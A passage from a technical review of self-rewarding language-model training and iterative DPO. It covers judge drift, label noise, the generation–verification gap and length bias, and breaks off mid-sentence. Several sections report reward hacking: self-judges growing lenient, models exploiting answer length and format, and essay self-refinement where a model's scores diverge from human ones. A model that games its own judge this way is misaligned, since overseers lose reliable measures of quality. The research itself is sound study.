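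Chen and colleagues' own method, TSO, kept improving, with scores of 6.43, 6.74 and 6.96. In half of its training pairs, the chosen answers came from people and a 175-billion-parameter model, and the rejected answers came from older or smaller models. TSO is therefore a poor test of how far self-judging can go, because it used information that a model training on its own answers lacks.

### Why later pairs teach less

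A preference pair is useful only if its two answers differ in quality and the judge can tell which is better. Training improves the policy's worst answers as well as its best ones, so the two answers in each pair become closer in quality. Wang and colleagues measured this in Llama-3.1-8B by having GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers. Over four rounds, the average gap between their scores shrank by a factor of nine. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar.

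The effect on DPO is visible in its gradient, the direction in which a pair pushes the model's parameters θ:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

Here *r̂* is the margin, which starts each round at zero, so the first factor in parentheses starts at one half. The square brackets contain the change that would make the chosen answer more likely, minus the change that would do the same for the rejected one. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, these changes almost cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. But the constant varies from pair to pair, so we can't tell from the proof how similar the answers must be before learning stalls.

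Narrow gaps also make the labels less reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a quality gap of 3 produces about twenty correct verdicts for every wrong one. At one-ninth of that gap, the ratio is about 1.4 to one. DPO weights the label equally in both cases.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that its five-point rubric made further improvement hard to detect, because it often produced ties and scores rose towards the maximum as training went on. Part of this rise came from the judge becoming more lenient, not from better answers. After two rounds of judge training, the mean score it gave the original model's answers to a fixed set of prompts had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7.

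When a judge's grades bunch together, more prompts end in ties and yield no preference pair. Suppose a judge grades each of four equally good answers three times, giving a 4 or a 5 with equal probability. All four averages coincide for about 4% of prompts. If the judge gives a 5 nine times out of ten, that share rises to 29%. The remaining prompts yield pairs only because the grades vary randomly. Grading each answer more times breaks more of the ties, but it doesn't make these pairs more informative.

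### Taking answers from past and future models

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to take the two halves of a pair from different stages of training. Each round has four steps.

1. The current model and the original model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model grades all of them.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
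3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores the best of these above the chosen answer, it takes that answer's place.
4. DPO then trains the current model, not the temporary one, on the upgraded pairs.

Each round of this method trains two models, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-judging. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.94%, while ordinary self-judging reached 19.92%. Most of the improvement came from the past model. A version without the future model, run for four rounds, scored 14.35%, 20.96%, 24.75% and 25.73%. Its lead over ordinary self-judging was only 1.1 points in the first round, when the past and current models are identical and the method only adds samples. The lead then grew to 4.0 and 7.2 points before narrowing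 to 5.8. This roughly fits the idea that the shrinking gap between chosen and rejected answers had been limiting the ordinary loop.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that the source of the rejected answers matters. They ran one round of training, keeping the source of the chosen answers fixed and varying which model supplied the rejected ones. The starting model scored 3.87 on their in-house benchmark. Using its own answers as the rejected ones raised the score only to 3.90, while using answers from slightly weaker or slightly stronger models raised it to 4.12.

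The benefit of the past-and-future method varied between models. Qwen2.5-7B reached 34.01% after two rounds of the method, compared with 21.53% after four ordinary rounds, but Llama-3.1-70B gained only three points over the ordinary loop. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 4.79% after one round to 3.41% after two, about the same as with ordinary self-judging. With Auto-J as the judge, the second round lowered Llama-3.1-8B's length-controlled win rate from 26.61% to 19.87%, while its raw win rate rose from 31.30% to 35.40%. Keeping the two responses in each pair distinct gives DPO a stronger signal, but that signal still rewards whatever the judge favours.

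### What a model can recognise but seldom writes

Self-judging can only help if a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurement, the generation–verification gap. Let a model write many answers to a question and discard those it judges wrong. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. If *u* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and *w* is 1 for an answer the model keeps and 0 otherwise, then

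$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,u]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

The gap is therefore positive exactly when the model's verdicts correlate positively with the truth across its own answers. The same covariance condition determines whether optimising a proxy score raises true quality.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and keeps 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The answers it keeps are 77% correct, so the gap is 17 points. If training reproduces the kept answers exactly, the model's accuracy becomes 77%. What happens next depends on the kind of mistake the judge makes:

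- If each verdict is an independent draw with the same error rates, further rounds raise accuracy to 88%, 94% and 97%.
- If the judge always makes the same mistakes, the first round has already removed everything it can reject. The model now accepts every answer it writes, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 77%.

Song and colleagues measured the gap over repeated rounds, using Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The models reasoned about each answer before accepting or rejecting it, then trained on the accepted answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. The team also tried a quicker check on the 7-billion-parameter model, ranking answers by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", and the gap nearly vanished after one round.

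Some of the early improvement came from models learning to put their answers in the format the benchmark expected, rather than from better reasoning. In the two smaller models, this raised accuracy after the first round by more than the gap could account for. This is a reason to be wary of large first-round gains elsewhere.

The models' answers also became less varied. From round to round, the chance of getting at least one correct answer rose when the models had a few attempts per question, but fell when they had many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise correct answers they rarely wrote, so training made them less likely to give those answers.

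Whether there is a gap to exploit depends on the task and the model. On factual trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size, presumably because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap, which was 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%. Even in mathematics, some small models had no positive gap under nearly every method of checking, which may be why self-judging did so little for Llama-3.2-3B. These experiments used models without chat training and questions with right or wrong answers, so the exact number of useful rounds may not carry over to open-ended chat.

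Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how such a loop can help even though it adds no information. A model may give a high score to an answer it rarely samples. Training can make that answer easy to produce, which they call sharpening. In the simplest version, the score is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole answer, so sharpening concentrates the model's output on its most likely answer. In tests on seven models and six tasks, picking the most likely of 50 sampled answers often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step.

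Huang and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of one over the probability of the model's most likely answer. If the model produces that answer once in a thousand attempts, training needs on the order of a thousand times as many samples as it would if the answer were nearly certain.

Later work emphasises the risk more. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that, in reinforcement learning with rewards from the model itself, very different reward designs all sharpen the model's initial distribution. This helps when the model's confidence tracks correctness and entrenches errors when it doesn't. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), in a review of such results, adds that collapse depends on dataset size and that models whose initial answers are more spread out fare worse. *Theoretical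 Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models the training curve using a related gap, but measures both solving and verifying ability by the model's uncertainty, so the gap can close because the model has become certain of wrong answers.

### A convergence proof and its assumptions

Against this record of stalls, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a guarantee for repeated rounds. Its reward is again the log-probability that the current model gives to its own answer. After *T* rounds with *n* examples each, the paper bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its likeliest answer, *y\*_T*, a probability of no more than 1 − δ:

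$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*|x)\le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A+B}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = c^{-1/2}, \qquad B = \sqrt{\kappa_0 \big/ (1+\sqrt{nc})^{\,T-1}}$$

The symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. κ₀ is the average of one over the probability of the starting model's most likely answer, so it is large for an unconfident model. The bound falls with the square root of the sample size, and *B*, the term containing κ₀, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. *A* does not depend on the number of rounds. The paper links this pattern to the early gains and later plateaus seen in experiments.

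This result depends largely on its definition of success, which is that the model is confident in its own most likely answer, whether or not that answer is any good. With exact updates, each round raises all the probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales them. If β = 1 and a prompt has three possible answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first answer has a probability of 98% after three rounds. If that answer is wrong, the model now gives a wrong answer nearly every time, and this counts as convergence under the theorem. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model like Llama-3.2-3B failing to improve. It also doesn't cover a judge that scores answers against a rubric, as in the experiments above.

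The proof also assumes that the class of models can represent the optimum of each update, and that β is no larger than about 1/√*n*. It requires two constants to be positive on every prompt and in every round. One is γ, the gap in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The other is *c*, the lowest probability the model ever gives to its most likely answer.

The assumption about *c* already includes most of what the theorem seems to prove. Because the assumption also applies to the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/*c*. The term that shrinks with further rounds is therefore never larger than the term that remains, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. A poor starting model also makes *c* small, which raises the term that further rounds can't reduce.

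For long answers, *c* is tiny. If the most likely answer has 300 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. With γ = 1, the bound would be uninformative until each round had tens of trillions of examples, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained on a few thousand pairs per round.

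## What goes wrong when the judge changes along with the writer

In self-judging, a model uses the same parameters to write answers and to grade them. Every DPO update therefore changes the grades the model will give next, even though the loss doesn't refer to them. Yuan and colleagues hoped the grades would improve, though they expected the effect to saturate in practice. If the grades get worse instead, the preference pairs for the next round get worse too.

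Zhu and colleagues describe the connection in terms of gradients. Let *L*_judge measure how badly the model judges a fixed set of answers, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss that trains the answers. One small update of size η changes the judging loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{judge}} \approx -\,\eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{judge}} \cdot g\big)$$

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive, and training on answers also improves the judging. Wrong preference labels can turn *g* far enough to make the product negative, so that the same update damages the judge. Zhu and colleagues prove this only for a single update, so experiments are needed to show whether the damage grows from round to round.

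### Agreement on the model's current answers

Their main measure is self-reward fidelity, the model's agreement with an oracle about answers from its own current policy:

$$\text{fidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r_\theta(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here *o* is the oracle's score and *r_θ* is the model's own, both between 0 and 1. If the scores are yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree. Yuan and colleagues measured M1's 78.7% on a fixed set of human-written answers. Fidelity is measured on fresh answers from the policy, so it can change when either the judge or the answers change.

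The oracle is GPT-5, so the "truth" is another model's judgement. Answer quality is also measured by GPT-5, as the share of answers it approves. The main experiments train models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on prompts from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and each model labels its own answers safe or unsafe.

Fidelity leaves out something that matters for training. Llama-3.1-8B started with 89.9% of its answers safe and a fidelity of 84.8%. A judge that called every answer safe would have had a higher fidelity, 89.9%, and would have produced no preference pairs. Two very different judges could also both have a fidelity of 84.8%:

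- One approves no unsafe answers but rejects some safe ones. It never prefers an unsafe answer to a safe one.
- The other approves every unsafe answer and rejects a few safe ones. Whenever it ranks a safe answer against an unsafe one, it prefers the unsafe one.

Training on the first judge's pairs should do little harm, but training on the second judge's pairs would make the policy less safe. Fidelity that is high enough for one model or task may therefore be too low for another.

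### Flipped labels and a frozen judge

Llama-3.1-8B improved from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds of training on its own unaltered verdicts, and its fidelity rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. Zhu and colleagues then repeated the experiment but, in the first round only, flipped a random share of the verdicts that had agreed with GPT-5. Flipping 5% of them lowered the starting fidelity to 80.6%, and quality rose by 0.3 points over the three rounds. Flipping 15% lowered the starting fidelity to 72.1%, and quality fell by 13.3 points.

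Wrong labels can harm preference training whether or not the model judges itself. To separate this harm from the effect of a changing judge, Zhu and colleagues ran two versions of each experiment, with the same first update on the same answers and corrupted pairs. After that, one version used the updated model as its judge, and the other used a frozen copy of the original model. In both versions, the policy kept training and writing new answers.

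The table shows the changes in answer quality, in percentage points. The first-round figures are the total change minus the later change.

| Correct verdicts flipped | Starting fidelity | First round | Rounds 2–3, self-judging | Rounds 2–3, frozen judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 10% | 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 15% | 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
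| 80% | 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

In the first three rows, training on the corrupted labels did almost no direct harm, and in two of them the answers improved. Nearly all the damage came in rounds 2 and 3, after the label flipping had stopped. The two versions differed only in whether the judge's parameters changed after the first round, so the gap between them measures the effect of letting the judge change. The first update barely affected the answers, but it evidently made the model a worse judge, and the later rounds trained on its mistakes.

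When the labels are good, a frozen judge improves quality slightly less than self-judging does. In the run without flipped labels, final quality was 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% with self-judging. Letting the judge change gained 0.7 points in that run but lost 12.7 points at a starting fidelity of 72.1%. These are single runs on one model and one task. The results are also somewhat uneven, since self-judging lost only 9.2 points after the first round at a starting fidelity of 67.8%, less than at 72.1%. The difference between the two kinds of judge is much larger than this unevenness.

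Three rounds are also too few to show that a frozen judge is safe. Zhu and colleagues' experiments show that freezing the judge prevents one kind of feedback, but a policy can still over-optimise a judge that never changes, as Gao and colleagues found with fixed reward models.

### How much error the loop tolerates

Some models start below the fidelity they need to improve. Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8%, and three rounds of training on its own unaltered verdicts cut its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. When Zhu and colleagues corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts, raising its starting fidelity to about 80%, it improved for one or two rounds and then levelled off. Correcting only 10% or 20% wasn't enough for sustained improvement.

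The two Qwen models in the study, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, were more stable than the Llama models, whose fidelity fell as training went on. The smaller Qwen model improved from 62.4% to 69.6% over three rounds on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. However, prompts chosen or edited to mislead the judge could make quality fall even in models that improved on ordinary prompts.

A developer can check fidelity with fairly few labelled answers. For one trained model, estimates from 256 labelled answers had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and even 32 gave a rough estimate. The labels have to come from people or a stronger model, so the check needs a little of the outside supervision that self-judging was meant to replace.

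A different experiment seems at first to show much greater tolerance for wrong labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with three rounds of iterative DPO. Their judge was a separate preference model, which they trained once and then kept fixed. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the original labels and scored the results. The win rate below is the share of test prompts on which the trained model's answer got a higher gold score than the starting model's.

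| Labels flipped before training the judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 53.4% | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 16.8% |

The answers still improved over rounds when 30% of the labels were flipped. With 45% flipped, they were worse than the starting model's after the first round, and the win rate kept falling.

Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If people prefer the first of two answers with probability *p*, and a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the labels favour that answer with probability *p*_ε, where

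$$p_\varepsilon - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The preference shrinks to 40% of its original size when ε is 0.3 and to 10% when ε is 0.45. The number of labels needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of its size, so the judge would need about 6 times as many labels in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. With only about 4,700 training prompts, the second judge probably learned accidental patterns, some of which happened to favour bad answers.

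The percentages of flipped labels in the two experiments aren't comparable. Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in the judge's training data, and the judge could average out random errors over thousands of examples before it graded anything. Zhu and colleagues put the errors directly into the policy's preference pairs, and the policy then became the next judge. Their model also already gave safe answers about 90% of the time, so it had far more room to get worse than to improve. In both experiments, a fixed judge tolerated a good deal of random error.

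Zhang and colleagues also ran the same three-round loop without added label noise to compare two judges, their separate preference model and DPO's implicit reward, which comes from the policy itself. The final win rate, averaged over two comparisons, was 72.7% with the separate model and 66.8% with the implicit reward.

### Judge accuracy over rounds

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the judge's agreement with people rose by three points over two rounds. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tests the judge's accuracy in two ways after each of four rounds. One test compares its rankings with people's on 190 prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. In the other, the judge picks the best and worst of seven answers by the original model, and GPT-4 is used to check whether the judge ordered that pair correctly. Ties count as half correct.

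| Compared with | Training pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Answers only | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |
| People | Answers and gradings | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4 | Answers only | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 | Answers and gradings | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

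Agreement with people peaked after round 2 in both versions, then fell to its starting level or slightly below. According to the paper, it fell because the model's own answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in the test. Agreement with GPT-4 ended a little higher than it began. Training on gradings made a clear difference in the middle rounds, but by round 4 the two versions agreed with GPT-4 equally often. Differences of two or three points may be due to chance on tests of this size.

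Neither test measures fidelity, because the answers being judged come from people or from the original model. The judge's accuracy on those answers can hold steady while its accuracy on the policy's current answers falls.

The same experiment shows how quickly training can magnify a small bias in a judge. The meta-judge, which chooses between two gradings of one answer, at first chose the grading with the higher score 63% of the time. Those choices became training pairs, and after one round of training it chose the higher score 98% of the time. When the two scores were equal, it also chose whichever grading came first more often, 88% of the time instead of 48%. The meta-judge was supposed to correct the judge, but the two shared parameters, so training changed both.

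### The same split without any training

A model's judgements of its own work can drift away from people's judgements even when its parameters stay fixed. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays, starting with 23 essays by human applicants.

1. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes.
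2. The author rewrote the essay using the scores and the suggestions.
3. The two repeated this five times, with some of the earlier drafts and feedback still in view.

People with a background in the humanities then scored every version against the same rubric. Three people graded each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. When GPT-3.5 was both writer and judge, its scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell for the final version. The human and model scores both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising for later drafts.

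Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 grade each essay without the earlier drafts and feedback. Those scores stayed close to the human ones, so using the same model as author and judge wasn't enough to make the scores diverge. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when the author and judge were given the same history, whether that was one earlier round or three. When one was given a single round and the other three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although with 23 essays per setting a modest gap could go undetected.

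Pan and colleagues suggest that when an author and a judge share a model and a context, they misread the rubric in the same way, so the author makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards. This is only loosely comparable to self-judging in a training loop, where the judge doesn't usually see earlier drafts and earlier rounds influence it through its parameters.

### Shielding the judge from the updates

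Freezing the judge prevents its grading from improving. Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise, Projection Decoupling Defense, which lets the model change but weakens the parts of each update that would most affect its verdicts.

1. Before training, the original model answers 16 questions. These question–answer pairs serve as fixed probes throughout.
2. At the start of each round, the method computes a verdict score for each probe, which is the log-probability of "safe" minus the log-probability of "unsafe". It then finds the direction in parameter space that changes each score fastest.
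3. During the round, it splits every DPO update into a part that lies within those 16 directions and a part that doesn't. It halves the first part and leaves the second alone.

If Δ is the proposed update and the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the 16 directions, the update becomes

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

To a first approximation, this halves the effect of the update on the 16 verdict scores. It adds only about 2.4% to the running time, since 16 directions are very few in a model with billions of parameters.

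For the three models that improved under ordinary self-judging, the method lowered final quality by 0.2 to 0.3 points. For Llama-3.2-3B, it raised final quality from 45.4% under ordinary self-judging to 84.4%. The model had started at 88.6%, so it would have done better with no self-judging.

The method doesn't distinguish changes in the verdicts that would be good from those that would be bad. Zhu and colleagues checked this afterwards in a stable run of Llama-3.1-8B, using labels from the oracle. Weighted by squared size, 45% of the update components that the method had removed would have improved the judge, 40% would have harmed it, and the effect of the rest was unclear. Removing the components entirely, with α = 1, lowered the final quality in that run by 1.7 points. So the method is worth using mainly when there is already reason to think the judge is getting worse.

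### Using agreement to find reliable labels

Other remedies try to identify doubtful labels rather than change the updates. CREAM, a method from 2025, compares how successive versions of the model rank the same answers. Training proceeds almost as usual when the rankings agree. When they disagree, CREAM adds a DPO loss with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

Suppose the ordinary loss has weight *C* and the swapped one has weight 1 − *C*. The push towards the chosen answer is then proportional to *C* − σ(*r̂*) instead of 1 − σ(*r̂*), where *r̂* is the DPO margin. At the start of a round σ(*r̂*) is one half, so with *C* = 0.8 the push is 0.3 instead of 0.5. It disappears once the model's implied probability of preferring the chosen answer reaches 80%. With *C* = 0.5, the pair has no effect at the start. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar softening in their loop, replacing the firm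 label with the judge's estimated probability, and the final average win rate rose from 72.7% to 74.3%.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, CREAM slowed the collapse of Llama-3.2-3B but didn't stop it. Final quality was 56.4%, compared with 45.4% under ordinary self-judging. CREAM made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B was already improving. This fits how the method works, since two successive versions of a model can make the same mistake and rank the answers in the same wrong order.

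Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, look for disagreement within a single version of the model. A model trained with DPO contains two possible judges, which are its reply when a prompt asks which answer is better and DPO's implicit reward. In ordinary self-judging on Mistral-7B, the two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as they would by chance. This is probably because the prompted judge chose correctly only about half the time, as it did on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels.

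Their method, SCIR (Self-Consistent Internal Rewards), starts each round with unlabelled pairs of answers. At every training step, both judges estimate which answer is better. An extra loss pulls each judge's estimate towards the other's when the other is more than 70% confident. It also rewards confident estimates, so that the two judges can't both settle on 50%. DPO then uses only the pairs on which the judges agree.

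Three rounds of SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9%. Ordinary self-judging left it almost unchanged at 10.7%, and a strong external reward model raised it to 15.9%. SCIR's answers also doubled in length, which the length correction may not fully offset. On the stronger Mistral-7B-Instruct, SCIR raised the win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, but the third round added only 0.2 points.

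Agreement is useful evidence when the two judges make independent mistakes. If one of two such judges is right 70% of the time and the other 60%, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. If they make the same mistakes, agreement adds nothing. Both of SCIR's judges depend on the same parameters, and the extra loss trains them to agree whether or not they are right, so their agreement could become less informative as training goes on. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct, however, the judges' accuracy on the RewardBench pairs where they agreed rose over the rounds with SCIR and fell under ordinary self-judging.

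It is less clear which part of SCIR produces the improvement. Zhou and colleagues repeated the third round on Mistral-7B, removing one component at a time. The full method raised the win rate from 18.5% to 24.9%. Without the loss that pulls the judges together, the win rate still rose to 22.7%. It also rose without the DPO step, to 22.4%, because that loss trains the implicit reward and therefore the policy. Each omission lowered the result by little more than two points, and a single win rate at this level has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

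## How a taste for long answers builds up over rounds

Length bias is the easiest judge bias to measure because it only requires counting. When Yuan and colleagues ran their loop on Llama 2 70B, the average answer length on AlpacaEval grew from 1,092 for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. These figures are presumably in characters, the benchmark's usual unit. The first round lengthened answers by 42% and the second by 64%.

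Yuan and colleagues say that length may account for some of the rise in win rate. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because the later models also beat a baseline by larger margins when the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written which. But human readers can share a judge's taste for long answers, so this check doesn't rule out length as the full explanation.

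### How a small preference grows

The bias builds up in four steps:

1. The judge slightly favours longer answers.
2. The chosen answers are therefore longer, on average, than the rejected ones.
3. DPO makes answers like the chosen ones more likely, so the policy writes at greater length.
4. The next round draws its candidates from the longer-winded policy, and the judge again favours the longest.

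The judge's preference for long answers is well documented. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores a reward model gave to 4,000 answers and finds that they correlate strongly with length.

Even a weak correlation between a judge's scores and answer length can produce a large length gap between chosen and rejected answers. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's quality plus a small bonus for length, where the two are independent and normally distributed, and quality has five times the standard deviation of the bonus. The correlation between score and length is then about 0.2. The loop trains on the best and worst of four answers, which differ in length by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. If lengths have a standard deviation of 400 characters, the chosen answer is on average about 160 characters longer.

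Now suppose training has made the candidates more alike, as Wang and colleagues observed, so that quality varies only as much as the bonus does. The correlation rises to 0.71 and the gap to about 580 characters. Length now decides far more of the judge's verdicts, even though the bonus for length is the same as before.

Length gaps in real training data can be even larger. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used DPO's implicit reward to judge 16 answers and paired the best with the worst. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

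Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, measured the effect of training on a model's own answers more cleanly by keeping the same outside judge, the ranking model PairRM, and changing only who wrote the answers. After one round on answers from other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote 1,623 characters on average, with a plain win rate of 16.4% and a length-controlled win rate of 20.8%. After one round on its own answers, it wrote 2,198 characters on average, with a plain win rate of 25.2% and a length-controlled win rate of 23.7%. Training on its own answers helped, but about two-thirds of the gain in plain win rate disappears after correcting for length.

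Shen and colleagues then split a fixed total of training pairs into different numbers of rounds. Using more rounds with fewer pairs each gave better peak performance but much longer answers, and they found that excessive length eventually hindered further improvement. They suspect the cause is the similarity of self-generated answers. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, their chosen and rejected answers scored 0.86, compared with 0.64 for answers from other models. Such similar pairs are hard for the judge to rank, but DPO still trains the model to favour one answer over the other.

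### How the loss itself can reward length

The change in log-probability that DPO compares between two answers is, for each answer, a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, the sums are 4 and 2, and the difference lowers the loss as if the policy had learned a preference. If the chosen answer is the shorter one, the difference is −2, and the same change per token raises the loss. When the change per token is negative, the signs reverse. The sum therefore mixes length into what should be a measure of preference, though it doesn't always favour long answers.

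Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested how much this matters. They took two subsets of UltraFeedback, a public set of about 60,000 preference pairs. The chosen answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each. Its average score over five benchmarks rose from 49.7% to 51.0% with the long-chosen pairs and fell to 40.6% with the short-chosen ones. Lu and colleagues then changed the loss to use equal numbers of tokens, sampled at random from the two answers. Training on the short-chosen pairs now left the average at 49.7%, so summing over unequal numbers of tokens had caused nearly all the damage.

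The sum has a more predictable effect when the implicit reward is used to judge answers. If the policy wrote the answers, each token's term in the sum is on average a KL divergence, which can't be negative, so each extra token tends to raise the reward. This may explain much of the 1,031-character gap.

One fix is to divide each sum by the answer's length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes DPO training that does this with β set to 5. For a 300-token answer, that corresponds to a β of about 0.017 in the ordinary loss. But averaging doesn't change the judge's preference for long answers. Shen and colleagues tried SimPO, a relative of DPO that averages log-probabilities and drops the reference model, over repeated rounds. It produced much longer answers than the other losses they tested.

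How fast answers lengthen also depends on the model. Lu and colleagues trained two models on fixed preference pairs, with and without updating the reference model during training. Updating it lengthened Tulu 2's answers from 372 to 400 tokens but shortened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 422 to 403. They attribute the shortening to Llama's more thorough earlier training. Shen and colleagues similarly found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length.

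### When the two win rates separate

A model that writes shorter answers than its opponent usually has a plain win rate below its length-controlled win rate. As its answers become longer than the opponent's, the plain rate rises above the length-controlled one, and a widening gap suggests that the model is winning some comparisons because of length.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) recorded an extreme case in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They started from OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and ran three rounds of ordinary iterative DPO with Starling, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, as the judge. The model's plain win rate rose from 12.4% to 57.6%, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 17.7% to 45.5%. After the third round, its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of the opponent's.

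This small model had overtaken GPT-4 on the plain win rate. But its MT-Bench score had fallen from an initial 6.59 to 6.41, and it scored 18.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.1% for a version trained for only one round. Even the length-controlled win rate may overstate such a model's quality, because when nearly all its answers are far longer than the opponent's, few comparisons show how it would do at equal length.

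Self-judging can produce the same pattern on a smaller scale. Chen, Liu and colleagues had Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, grade its own answers against a rubric for two rounds. Its plain win rate rose from 10.7% to 17.8% after the first round and 17.9% after the second. Its length-controlled rate rose from 12.7% to 15.4%, then fell to 14.1%. That drop is about one standard error, so it may be noise, but it does not appear in the plain rate.

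### Ways to hold length down

Some remedies change which answers form a pair. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* treats answers with nearly the same score as equally good and uses length to decide between them. If *S*_max and *S*_min are the best and worst scores for a prompt, the chosen answer is the shortest one scoring at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

The rule chooses the shortest answer in a band at the top of the score range and rejects the longest answer in an equally wide band at the bottom. The parameter ρ sets the width of each band as a fraction of the range. If scores run from 3.6 to 4.6 and ρ = 0.1, the rule chooses the shortest answer scoring 4.5 or more and rejects the longest scoring 3.7 or less. Setting ρ to 0 turns off the length control.

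DICE, proposed by Chen, Liu and colleagues, instead subtracts a fixed amount α per character from every score before picking the best and worst answers. A random search finds the α that brings the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. In their first round, this cut the gap from 1,031 characters to −21. The method assumes that good answers are not longer than bad ones on average, and if they are, the penalty removes some real information about quality.

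Liu and colleagues put the penalty in the loss. Their method, iLR-DPO, uses

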